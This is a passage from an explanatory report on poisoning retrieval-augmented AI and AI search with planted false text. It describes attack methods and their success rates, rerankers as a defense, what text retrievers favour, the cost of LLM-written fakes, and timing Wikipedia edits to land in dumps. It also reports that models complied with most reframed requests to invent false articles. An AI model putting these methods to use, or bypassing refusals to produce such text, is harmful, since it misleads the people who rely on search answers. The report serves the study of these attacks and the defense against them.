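When three out of four documents were correct, GPT-4o almost never repeated a plain falsehood, but it repeated nearly half of the falsehoods that came with an endorsement and a date. Adding true passages therefore protects well against a simple false statement, such as a vandal's edit, but much less well against text that imitates an authoritative source. GPT-4o resisted plain falsehoods better than the other model did, but it was no better at resisting falsehoods presented as authoritative. Both models are now old, and we can't tell from this experiment whether current models check such claims more carefully.

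A planted document doesn't have to rank first either. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. But with Llama-3-8B, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 32% of the questions and ToxicRAG for 88%. The ranking figures are slightly too high because they also count documents planted for other questions, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

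Qian's SilentRetrieval, a fourth single-document attack, starts from the genuine passage that the retriever already ranks first for a question. It changes some of the words, using the retriever's parameters to keep the passage similar to the question and limiting how unnatural the wording becomes. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. The edited passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries, but the answering model endorsed the claim for only 57.5%. In a test modelled on a 21-million-passage Wikipedia, the passage reached the top ten for 74.2%.

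### Rerankers and irrelevant text

Most of these experiments used a retriever alone, but many working systems add a reranker. A retriever encodes each passage separately from the question. A reranker takes only the retriever's top candidates, perhaps 100, and processes each one together with the question, which is slower but allows a much finer comparison.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured how this affects known attacks. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions, retrieved 100 candidates, and used the MiniLM reranker to select the final five. The success rates below are for Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B. The last two rows are attacks that Yang and colleagues designed with rerankers in mind.

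| Attack | Retriever only | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Designed for rerankers, text only | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Designed for rerankers, with altered characters | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The older attacks succeed far less often, and the CorruptRAG template almost stops working. However, Yang and colleagues first trained the reranker on 1,000 further questions from the same set, and they appended the user's question to every candidate before the reranker scored it. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG get much of their rank from a copy of the question, so giving every passage the same copy removes their advantage. An operator could easily do this, but one who installs a reranker without these steps should not expect the same protection.

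Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested ordinary rerankers without such a step, with less reassuring results. They took random passages unrelated to the question and inserted the question at the start. One copy of the question put the passage in the top five of 100 candidates 37% of the time with a MiniLM reranker and 27% of the time with MonoT5-base. With three copies, the figures were 51% and 61%.

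Retrievers failed in a similar way. BGE-base, a widely used embedding model, rarely ranked a random passage highly when it contained one copy of the question. With three copies, it placed the passage in the top five of the whole MS-MARCO corpus 43% of the time. This rose to 75% when the three copies were in a jumble of words instead. Larger models were generally no more resistant. A planted passage can therefore meet the retrieval condition without being relevant, because retrieval scores partly measure shared wording.

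Tamber and Lin also tried the reverse, adding an unrelated sentence to a passage that answered the question. GPT-4o, rating relevance from 0 to 3, almost never judged a random passage with the question inserted to be relevant. But it gave the relevant passages with an unrelated sentence a 3 in 53% of cases and at least a 2 in 98%. The five retrievers they tested ranked these passages in the top five 33% to 66% of the time, though seldom first.

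This matters for the active route because a false sentence added to a good wiki paragraph benefits from the relevance of the text around it, and neither a retriever nor a reranker checks whether each sentence is true. A wiki editor may have an easier task than the experiment implies. Tamber and Lin added the altered passage to the corpus as a separate text, so it could compete with the original, whereas a wiki edit replaces the original.

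Yang and colleagues designed attacks for rerankers that rely mainly on better writing. A language model writes a passage that answers the question immediately, in a confident tone, and stays on the subject. The stronger version then changes about five characters per passage to raise the reranker's score. The attacker needs a reranker's parameters for this step, but the reranker doesn't have to be the one the operator uses. On MS-MARCO, passages tuned on MiniLM succeeded for 53.0% of questions against MiniLM and 51.4% against a different reranker, ELECTRA. With one planted passage, the stronger version still succeeded for 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS-MARCO questions.

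One weakness of this experiment is that Llama-3-8B answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions correctly with no attack, even with the reranker. A planted passage probably faces less competition in a system that often fails to find or use the right passage than it would in a better one.

### Short questions, known wording and assumed access

The main objection to all this research is that its tests favor the attacker. They use short factual questions, the attacker knows how the user will word them, and the researchers place the text in the corpus themselves. Later work has answered the objection about wording better than the other two.

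Zou and colleagues chose questions with a single factual answer because success is easy to count. Someone deciding whether to buy a Veldry is more likely to ask which water filter is best for an old house, which no single sentence can settle. AuthChain extends the tests to questions that combine several facts, and succeeds for an average of 87% of those in HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues also had a model check claims against retrieved text, and got the verdict they wanted for 97% of them. Both tasks still have one correct answer. Chang and colleagues say they have not tested open-ended questions, and the experiments on long reports by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, remain better evidence about those.

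Real users seldom type the exact question that an attacker has copied into a passage. An exact match helps the attacker but is not essential. After planting PoisonedRAG's passages, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five new versions of each question. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Rewording changed AuthChain's results by no more than six percentage points for any model and question set, and lowered the success rate of Yang and colleagues' strongest attack from 72.2% to 63.8%.

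These rewordings are an easy test because they still ask for the same fact in one complete sentence. Two harder tests gave larger drops. *One Shot Dominance* put three rounds of related conversation before the target question, and AuthChain's success with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the earlier conversation gave the model some support for the correct answer. Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that chooses its own search terms, which may match the planted question less well, and succeeded for 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three sets. AI search also rewrites questions before searching, so these lower figures are probably more realistic for it.

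Later work still assumes write access, but reduces the number of passages the attacker plants from five to one. How much this helps the attacker depends on how moderators behave. If each passage had a 50% chance of surviving until the system collects it, an invented figure, one CorruptRAG passage that works 97% of the time would succeed in about 48% of attempts. Five ordinary PoisonedRAG passages would succeed in about 75%, assuming that each survives independently and that the success rates for one to five planted passages on Natural Questions apply. All five would survive only 3% of the time, but the attack can succeed with fewer.

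On those assumptions, five plain passages work better than one sophisticated one. The advantage disappears if a moderator who finds one passage deletes all five, because they then survive or get removed together and succeed about half the time. Five similar passages are also more likely to attract a moderator's attention, which would make them less effective than the single passage.

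## How language models write the false text

In most of the attacks described so far, a language model wrote the false part of the planted passage. A model can write many false paragraphs with less effort than a person would need, and it can fit each one to a question. It is less certain whether retrievers and other models also favour text because a machine wrote it.

### Word swaps and masked phrases

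In *WikipediaBot*, Sharevski and Jachim (2020) designed software that would log in to Wikipedia and replace chosen words in an article with others from the same subject. It used a Markov chain, a table of the words that follow each pair of words in a sample of text. To replace a word, the software looked up the two words before it and picked at random from the words listed for that pair.

In a demonstration, Sharevski and Jachim replaced the word "Uyghurs" in part of Wikipedia's article on the Uyghurs, using 19 articles about Chinese history as the sample. Some replacements read naturally, such as "Manchus", but others did not, such as "War" in "Xinjiang War Autonomous Region". The researchers never submitted the edits to Wikipedia or tested whether readers would notice them. Their method is now only of historical interest, but one of their arguments still holds: a detector of machine-written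 text has little to find in an article if a person wrote all but a few words of it.

Pan and colleagues used BART, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Their software hid a name or phrase in a true Wikipedia passage, and BART used the surrounding sentences to fill the gap with something different. The software changed one phrase at a time so that later changes could fit earlier ones. For example, once "Santa Clara" had become "Atlanta", "California" could become "Georgia".

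For comparison, 104 paid workers altered the same passages by hand, for $1 each. With BM25 as the retriever, their 2,023 fakes lowered the best answering model's accuracy from 62.3% to 58.2%. BART's 18,233 fakes with changed names lowered it to 48.7%, but there were nine times as many. When the systems received the true passage together with one human fake and two by BART, most of the wrong answers came from BART's fakes. This is roughly the expected result if all three were equally deceptive, so the human writers had no visible advantage.

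The workers had made subtler changes, such as turning "every day" into "every day but Sunday". The subtlety helped little, probably because most of the answers were names, dates or places, and swapping one for another was enough. The fakes also fooled people, who answered 69% of questions correctly when given the true passage and the three fakes, compared with 87% when the other three passages were unrelated.

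### Four ways to write a false document

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* compared four ways of having GPT-3.5 write the text. The last column shows what each might produce for the Veldry.

| Method | What GPT-3.5 received | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | The question | An article about the jug, with any mistakes the model happens to make |
| Supporting document | The question and a false answer | An article arguing that the jug removes lead |
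| Minimal revision | The question, a false answer and a true article | A laboratory's report with only the lead result changed |
| Restatement | The question and a false answer | Ten sentences that all say the jug removes lead |

GPT-3.5 also generated the false answers. The researchers tested each method separately, adding one document per question to the corpus. They paired 1,500 encyclopedic questions from Natural Questions with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about Covid with a corpus of 3.3 million news passages. The planted passages made up at most about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus, and about 0.1% of the news corpus.

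They tested two retrievers, BM25 and a vector index called DPR, and two models that wrote the answers. FiD, a small model built for question answering, received 100 passages, and GPT-3.5 received ten. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a correct one.

| Questions | System | No attack | Free answer | Supporting document | Minimal revision | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
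| Encyclopedic | DPR, FiD | 49.7 | 47.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 30.5 |
| Encyclopedic | BM25, FiD | 41.2 | 39.3 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 14.6 |
| Encyclopedic | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Encyclopedic | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 3.5 |
| Covid news | DPR, FiD | 23.6 | 20.1 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 11.7 |
| Covid news | BM25, FiD | 29.0 | 18.9 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| Covid news | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
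| Covid news | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 24.7 | 8.6 |

Restatement reduced accuracy the most in every row. The largest relative loss was 87%, from 28.2% to 3.5%. The table counts only correct answers, so this loss is not an attack success rate. A system that gave a different wrong answer, or no answer, would lose as much accuracy as one that repeated the planted falsehood.

### Why crude repetition worked

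Retrieval explains part of this. The ten restatements share many words with the question, and BM25 ranked at least one of them in the top ten for 97% of the encyclopedic questions, compared with 73% for minimal revisions and 29% for supporting documents.

With DPR, restatements reached the top ten for 49% of these questions, compared with 67% for minimal revisions and 63% for free answers. They still did more damage than either, so they must have had a stronger effect once the model received them. The researchers suggest that the repetition overwhelmed the model with apparent evidence and distracted it from the true passages. These models had learned to pick short answers out of text, and almost every sentence in the restatements contained the same short answer.

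The number of passages may also help explain why restatements did more damage. The software cut documents into 100-word passages, so a restatement became about two passages on average, while a supporting document for an encyclopedic question became only about one. But on the news questions, restatements did more damage even though supporting documents produced more passages.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that vector retrievers also have biases that help this kind of text. They compared pairs of passages that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that were shorter, had the relevant sentence at the start, repeated the name in the question, or spelled that name as the question did.

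Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these preferences in one test. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one passage named the game three times but not the publisher. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria. Even the best retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher in less than 10% of such pairs. The test is deliberately harsh, since there is some reason to rank a passage lower when it is mostly about Nigeria. Still, a short list of sentences about the Veldry and lead would have most of the features that these retrievers prefer.

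The misinformation study's researchers say that people can spot restatements more easily than the other documents. They did not test this, though it is plausible because ten versions of one sentence look odd. In their only test with people, three students rated 50 supporting documents and 50 Wikipedia passages, and identified the source correctly 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The students improved during the test, so untrained readers may do worse.

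An attacker who wants to get text past human editors therefore has reason to choose a less effective method. A wiki editor would probably delete ten near-identical sentences about the Veldry, but might leave a report with one wrong number. The repeated sentences could survive in a company's document store, though they may work less well on newer models. In the test by Chang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o hardly ever repeated a plain falsehood when three out of four documents were correct.

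### News questions and encyclopedic questions

Some methods reduced accuracy more on news questions than on encyclopedic ones. With supporting documents, the four systems lost 14% to 20% of their accuracy on encyclopedic questions and 33% to 59% on Covid news. With free answers, they lost at most 6% on encyclopedic questions and 15% to 39% on news. Minimal revisions were about equally harmful on both.

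One reason is that the planted text had less competition in the news corpus. The top 100 passages that DPR retrieved from Wikipedia included the right answer for 83% of questions, and the first passage with the answer ranked eighth on average. In the news corpus, the top 100 included the answer for only 58% of questions, and the first passage with it ranked 18th on average. BM25 also ranked supporting documents in the top ten for 76% of the news questions, far more often than for encyclopedic ones.

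The systems' training may have contributed to the difference, because FiD and DPR had both trained on Natural Questions and the news questions were less familiar to them. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the combination of BM25 and GPT-3.5 had no such special training and showed the largest difference for supporting documents (20% against 59%).

GPT-3.5 also made more harmful mistakes about the news when it answered freely. The researchers suggest that its training relied heavily on Wikipedia. A little-known product like the Veldry is probably an easier target for an attacker than the capital of France, since few true passages would contradict the planted one.

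### What the text costs

In 2023, generating a false 200-word document cost $0.01 to $0.04 in OpenAI fees, or $15 to $60 for 1,500 documents. At the rate Pan and colleagues paid their workers, who took about five minutes per passage, 1,500 documents would cost $1,500.

In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an article cost 1.45 cents on average across seven newer models. The price ranged from 0.13 cents with Grok-4.1-Fast to 4.34 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method from the 2023 study cost 1.14 cents per article. The comparison is rough because the articles may differ in length from 200 words. The average has not fallen much, but an attacker who accepts the cheapest model can now get 1,500 articles for about $2.

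The cost figures exclude failed requests. The models complied with only 32% of the researchers' direct requests to invent a false article, but with 70% of requests that used the instructions from the 2023 study. Refusals therefore raise the cost, but not enough to make it a serious obstacle.

The invented articles typically cited real institutions, such as government agencies, alongside experts who do not exist. Chang and colleagues found in their experiments that similar claims to authority made planted passages more effective. An automated fact-checker found support for 53% of the claims in the invented articles, and for 76% when the models instead used the 2023 study's method to rewrite a true article. A reader who checks a few sentences of a rewritten article may well find only true ones.

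Checking an article with the automated fact-checker cost 17.9 cents on average, 12 times as much as generating one and 169 times as much as generating one with the cheapest model. A moderator who had to verify every post about water filters would spend far more than the attacker did.

### Do machines favour machine-written text?

A planted passage might have a further advantage if retrievers prefer text written by language models, a preference researchers call source bias. To test for it, researchers have a model rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning, put both versions in one corpus, and compare how a retriever ranks them.

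Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that the bias toward machine-written text depends on the retriever's training. After training only on unlabelled text, Contriever, a vector retriever, ranked the correct human passage first for 27.7% of questions about scientific claims and the machine version first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of questions with passages marked as relevant, it ranked the human passage first for 24.0% and the machine version first for 31.0%. Other retrievers without this further training had no consistent preference. E5, for example, favoured machine text on the scientific claims and human text on Natural Questions.

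Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 sets of questions and got similar results. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every set, though the margin was not always statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models, such as BGE, gave mixed results. Training three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO shifted all three towards machine text. Both groups found that changing the training changed the preference, which is good evidence that training can cause the bias.

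Researchers agree less about why retrievers rank machine text higher. One proposed explanation is that machine text is more predictable, meaning that a language model can more easily guess each next word. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are also more predictable on average, so a retriever might learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. However, the correlation between predictability and retrieval score was tiny, between -0.02 and -0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Predictability is probably a small part of the explanation at most.

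Retrievers' bias toward machine-written text is fairly small. On MS MARCO, machine-written versions took 51% to 56% of the top five places with the five relevance-trained retrievers, a share that gives higher places more weight. An unbiased retriever would give them 50%, and the highest share on any of the 14 datasets was 67%. Copying the question into the passage helps an attacker far more than this bias does. The bias gives an attacker no advantage over true pages that a language model wrote.

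Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, compared useful and false machine-written pages. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages through Google and gradually added up to 20 pages written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. When the added pages were search-optimized articles based on the real ones, all 20 together made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top ten results. This happened whether BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages. Answers stayed about as accurate as before because most of the articles were correct.

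The false pages did much worse than the search-optimized articles. With BM25, they took 19% to 24% of the top ten places when they made up half or more of the pool. With GPT-5-nano, they took less than 0.1%, and the answers almost never cited them. But GPT-5-nano had written the false pages without access to the real ones, whereas the search-optimized articles used the real pages' content and rarer keywords. The gap therefore reflects how well the text fitted the questions as much as whether it was true. An attacker who revises a true article would presumably do better.

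The answering model may have no preference for machine-written text as such. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared different ways of shortening retrieved documents, some of which used a language model. Once the researchers controlled for how much of the needed information each method kept, accuracy differed by no more than one or two percentage points between text written by a language model and text that was not. Earlier research had conflicted, with one group finding that models favour generated text even when it is wrong, and another that factual accuracy matters more. The new result suggests that some apparent preferences for machine text are really preferences for text that contains the answer, and a planted passage always contains an answer, though a false one.

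AI search engines cite pages even when a machine wrote them. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on pages that AI search had cited and classed about 16% of them as machine-written, and 28% of those cited by Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly all of the pages classed as machine-written came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. These figures don't show that AI search prefers machine-written pages, because we don't know what share of the available pages were machine-written. The detector may also have misclassified some pages.

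### Fifteen features of a page

A language model can add statistics, citations or a summary to a page at almost no cost, and many guides to generative engine optimization recommend this. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT retrieves and cites pages with these features more often. The study covered only ChatGPT because its interface showed which pages it had retrieved.

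They used questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches that comes with a list of useful pages for each question. They compared 894 of these pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 that it had not, and separately compared 229 cited pages with 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited. ChatGPT also judged which of 15 features each page had. The researchers then fitted the model

logit Pr[Y = 1] = β₀ + Σ β_f X_f

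Y is 1 if ChatGPT retrieved the page (or, in the other analysis, cited it), and X_f is 1 if the page has feature f. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a feature multiplies the odds by e to the power β_f, called the odds ratio. The model also allowed for differences between questions. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation |
|---|---|---|
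| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Citations in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Early summary | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Plain-language explanations | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | 0.73 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if a page without technical terms had a 20% chance of being retrieved, an otherwise similar page with them would have a 36% chance. The result for fluent prose is surprising, because language models are best at fluency. Perhaps BrowseComp's obscure questions, such as which football teams got two yellow cards each in a match with a Brazilian referee, often lead to pages of records and tables with little prose.

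These are all associations from one chatbot, and they do not show that adding a feature to a page would improve its chances. Pages with statistics and technical terms may come from established sites that rank well for other reasons, and the regression did not adjust for the site. When Guerra and colleagues published their own pages, five of the favourable features together made no detectable difference.

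Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, show that comparisons between websites can be misleading. Every day for 90 days, they collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet. Across websites, pages with a summary box had 21% more citations, and pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18% more. But the most-cited sites also used these features more, and when Chen and Koudas compared pages only with others on the same website, neither difference was statistically significant.

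Within a site, a page still got 15.5% more citations when its best paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to a question people asked. But page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, compared with 32% for whether ChatGPT's own search returned the page. A language model can easily write a paragraph that closely matches a question about the Veldry, but the attacker still has to get it onto a page that the search returns.

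## Editing Wikipedia and other public wikis

The search often returns Wikipedia articles, which almost anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues class Wikipedia as an open-edit site, where an attacker can rewrite existing text, whereas on a forum they can only add a comment. Of the bad edits that volunteers catch, they undo about half within minutes, but some false articles have stayed up for years.

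### What happens to an edit

Suppose someone adds a sentence to the article on water filters claiming that the Veldry removes 95% of the lead. Software called the edit filter first checks the edit against a set of conditions and can block it. If the edit gets through, ClueBot NG, a program that has run on English Wikipedia since 2010, uses a neural network to estimate whether the edit is vandalism, and undoes it if so. Other tools score edits for quality to help volunteers decide which to check first.

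These tools are good at catching blatant damage, such as insults or missing paragraphs. The sentence about lead has normal grammar and a plausible number, so a program that doesn't check facts can easily miss it. Volunteers then have to catch it. Some, called patrollers, look through recent changes across the site, and others watch particular articles. Anyone who doubts the sentence can revert the edit, which restores the previous version. If the attacker keeps adding the sentence back, an administrator can block the account or protect the page, for example by closing it to new and unregistered users.

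New Wikipedia articles get closer attention than edits to existing ones. Patrollers review every new article, according to *TomWikiAssist*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian.

Wikipedia also requires a published source for the claims in an article, and any editor may remove a claim that has none. An attacker can easily add a citation, though, so this safeguard works only if somebody reads the source. Editors could also once judge newcomers by their prose. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes a panel held by the nonprofit, which teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that editors used to trust people whose writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Promoters also had to work hard to imitate the site's neutral tone, but they can now use a language model to produce coherent, informed-sounding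 text in that tone.

Many other public wikis run on the same free software, so they also keep every old version of a page and let editors restore it. But they usually have far fewer editors. On the household-goods wiki from the earlier example, three regulars might check the changes once a week.

### How long bad edits last

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports a fuller set of reversion times for English Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022, including the figure given earlier that 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

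| Time until editors undid the edit | Share of reverted edits |
|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | about 50% |
| Over 30 minutes | about 35% |
| Over 1 hour | about 32% |
| Over 1 day | about 10% |

If editors haven't caught a bad edit in the first half hour, they will probably take more than an hour to catch it, and quite possibly more than a day.

The researchers found reversions by searching editors' comments for phrases that usually accompany them. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, so the measured times are too short when the bad edit was older. A bigger limitation is that the data include only edits that somebody undid, which leaves out any false sentence that nobody noticed. The share of false edits that last more than a day is therefore probably above 10%, but we can't tell from these data how far above. The measurement also ended five months before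 the release of ChatGPT, and far fewer people could produce fluent false text in bulk then.

### Live pages and dumps

An edit can reach an AI system through the live article or through one of the dumps described earlier. AI companies can also pay for tailored access to the data, according to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*.

How much a short-lived edit matters depends on whether the system uses the live page, a saved copy or a dump. Suppose that 100 people a day ask about the Veldry and lead, and that the false sentence stays up for five minutes. A system that reads the live page for every question would retrieve the sentence for an average of about 0.35 questions (100 × 5/1,440). If the system fetched the page during those five minutes and reused the copy for a day, the sentence could affect about 100 answers. If the sentence got into a dump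 that a chatbot used for 30 days, it could affect 3,000.

An attacker who wants to get into a dump benefits from knowing when the software will copy the article. In the period that *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined, making a dump of English Wikipedia took nearly a day. Several programs ran side by side, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. Their speed changed little from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia published live statistics on their progress. The time of the next copy was therefore roughly

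tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

where tᵢ is the time at which the software copies article i, t₀ is the time at which the dump starts, and the marks ′ refer to the previous dump. If the software reached the water-filter article nine hours after the start last time, it would probably do so again. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. Uncertainty about the previous copying time added roughly another 30.

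If someone adds the sentence about lead 40 minutes before the software copies the article, and an editor reverts it 20 minutes after the copy, the live article is wrong for an hour, but the dump will contain the sentence permanently.

The edit can miss the dump in two ways. It may come after the software has copied the article, or an editor may revert it before then. The share of edits that get in is therefore

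A = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ) × (1 − Rᵢ)

Here n is the number of articles. Lᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes too late and 0 otherwise, and Rᵢ is the probability that editors have already undone it. Editing earlier makes an edit less likely to be late but more likely to be undone. The best timing gave the 6.5% estimate mentioned earlier. The researchers could only narrow the copying time to an interval, so they made the assumption least favorable to the attacker in each term. They counted an edit only if it came before the interval started and survived until it ended.

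Timing still helps a lot. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. Dumps are about 15 days apart, so an edit made at a random moment and lasting 2.5 hours has about a 0.7% chance of being in one (2.5/360). Timing the edit raises that about ninefold, to an estimated 6.5%. This estimate relies on the reversal times in the table, so it applies to edits that are about as easy to catch as those were. An attacker whose edit nobody notices doesn't need to time it, because the sentence will be in every later dump.

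One of the two remedies the researchers proposed was for Wikipedia to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole day. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a random malicious edit. The calculation assumes that every such edit lasts 2.5 hours and that nobody uses new accounts to restore it, although by the researchers' own figures about a tenth of these edits last more than a day.

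The second remedy seems better. Wikipedia would hold back each dump for a day or so and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of bad edits still present from about 50% to 10%, counting only edits that somebody eventually catches. Neither remedy helps against a false statement that looks fine to a human reviewer.

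Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* came out. It is unclear whether Wikimedia has since changed the order or timing of its dumps. The paper records that six image datasets adopted a separate protection it had recommended, but no change at Wikipedia. An operator can do something similar without Wikimedia's help by waiting a few days after a dump, then using the public edit history to remove any text that editors have since deleted.

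### Hoaxes that lasted for years

From 2012 to 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on Chinese Wikipedia about events in medieval Russia that never happened. One detailed the soil and refining methods of a fictional silver mine at Kashin, a real town. The longest article, almost the length of a novel, covered three invented Tatar uprisings.

Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to create the appearance of support. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award for her work. That June, a Chinese novelist researching the silver mine asked Russian speakers to check the references and found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Zhemao then apologized. She had no advanced degree and was not fluent in Russian. She had put Russian sources through translation software and made up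 whatever she couldn't understand.

The hoax lasted because editors checked that articles had proper sources and weren't obvious plagiarism, but didn't check whether obscure foreign books supported the text. Her article on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people even passed close review to become a "featured article", Chinese Wikipedia's label for its best work, and other editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

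Zhemao's hoax is a strong counterexample to the claim that bad edits soon disappear, though one case doesn't show how often hoaxes succeed. She wrote her articles by hand. At the average price given earlier, a language model could now generate 200 articles for about $3, although many of hers were much longer than those would be.

Volunteers have found machine-written hoaxes too. In 2023, editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair poor machine-written text. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* (2024) describes how the project's members learned to recognize stock phrases by getting ChatGPT to write in the same style. One founder, Ilyas Lebleu, said in 2024 that the group had to delete articles that sounded real but were entirely fake. Nobody has published data on how long these articles as a group stayed up before deletion.

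Fabricated references are a useful warning sign, but they may be less common than they were. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (hapticpaper, 2026) summarizes Wiki Education's check of articles written in its programs, and reports that invented citations were relatively rare. More often, a real source did not support the sentence that cited it. A Taiwanese news article, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), describes a machine-written passage in an entry on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real works in German and French. Both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Such citations are harder to catch than dead links, which a volunteer can spot in seconds, because someone has to find and read the source to discover that it is irrelevant.

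The source itself may also be machine-written. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia has found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them in its articles. Such sites often repeat real news, so the statements that cite them may still be true. But the number of references means that an attacker could publish a claim about the Veldry on an apparent news site, then cite it in the article on water filters, and many editors would accept the citation. In November 2026, Wikimédia France and Next announced a moderation tool aimed at these sites (Truong, 2026, *IA et faux médias*).

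### Busy pages, obscure pages and small languages

A false sentence probably lasts longest on a page that few people read. The article on a head of state has many watchers, and administrators often protect it, while an article on a brand of water jug may have no watchers. Obscure subjects also help an attacker at the retrieval stage, because a planted passage competes with fewer true ones, as the experiments on news questions suggested.

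Hardly anyone used to see an edit to an obscure Wikipedia article, which limited its value to an attacker. Chatbots have changed this somewhat, because they can repeat an article's contents to people who would never have opened it. According to Wiki Education, chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, and even obscure articles have become targets as a result. This claim is based on experienced editors' observations, without figures.

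Busy pages have errors too. Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 Thinking check each day's featured article for a month. The model flagged 56 possible errors, according to carwilb in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. Featured articles are among the most carefully reviewed on the site.

Smaller language editions tend to be easier to poison through dumps. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* repeated its estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The share of malicious edits that would get into a dump ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions were more vulnerable mainly because their dumps are shorter and more regular, which makes it easier to predict when a page will be copied. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether their volunteers are slower to revert bad edits.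 The estimate was low for some very small editions, such as Slovenian, because infrequent edits left the copying time uncertain, and the method assumes the worse outcome for the attacker when it is uncertain.

Staffing is probably also a problem. In November 2026 the Scots edition had 34,043 articles and three administrators. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written many thousands of its articles over several years, apparently in good faith. If nobody noticed the bad Scots for years, a wrong number in one article could presumably have stayed there indefinitely.

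### Rules on machine-written text

Wikipedia's language editions each make their own rules. The English edition tightened its rules several times in 2025 and 2026, and the German one banned machine-written articles.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | English: administrators may quickly delete machine-written pages that nobody reviewed |
| 24 November 2025 | English: no use of language models to write new articles from scratch |
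| 5 December 2025 | English: the edit filter starts looking for possible machine-written text |
| February 2026 | German: ban on articles generated with language models |
| 20 March 2026 | English: no use of language models to generate or rewrite article content |
| 16 September 2026 | English: the edit filter starts looking for citations that may come from a chatbot |
| 24 September 2026 | English: a warning appears when someone pastes text with a chatbot's metadata; other editions follow on 8 October |

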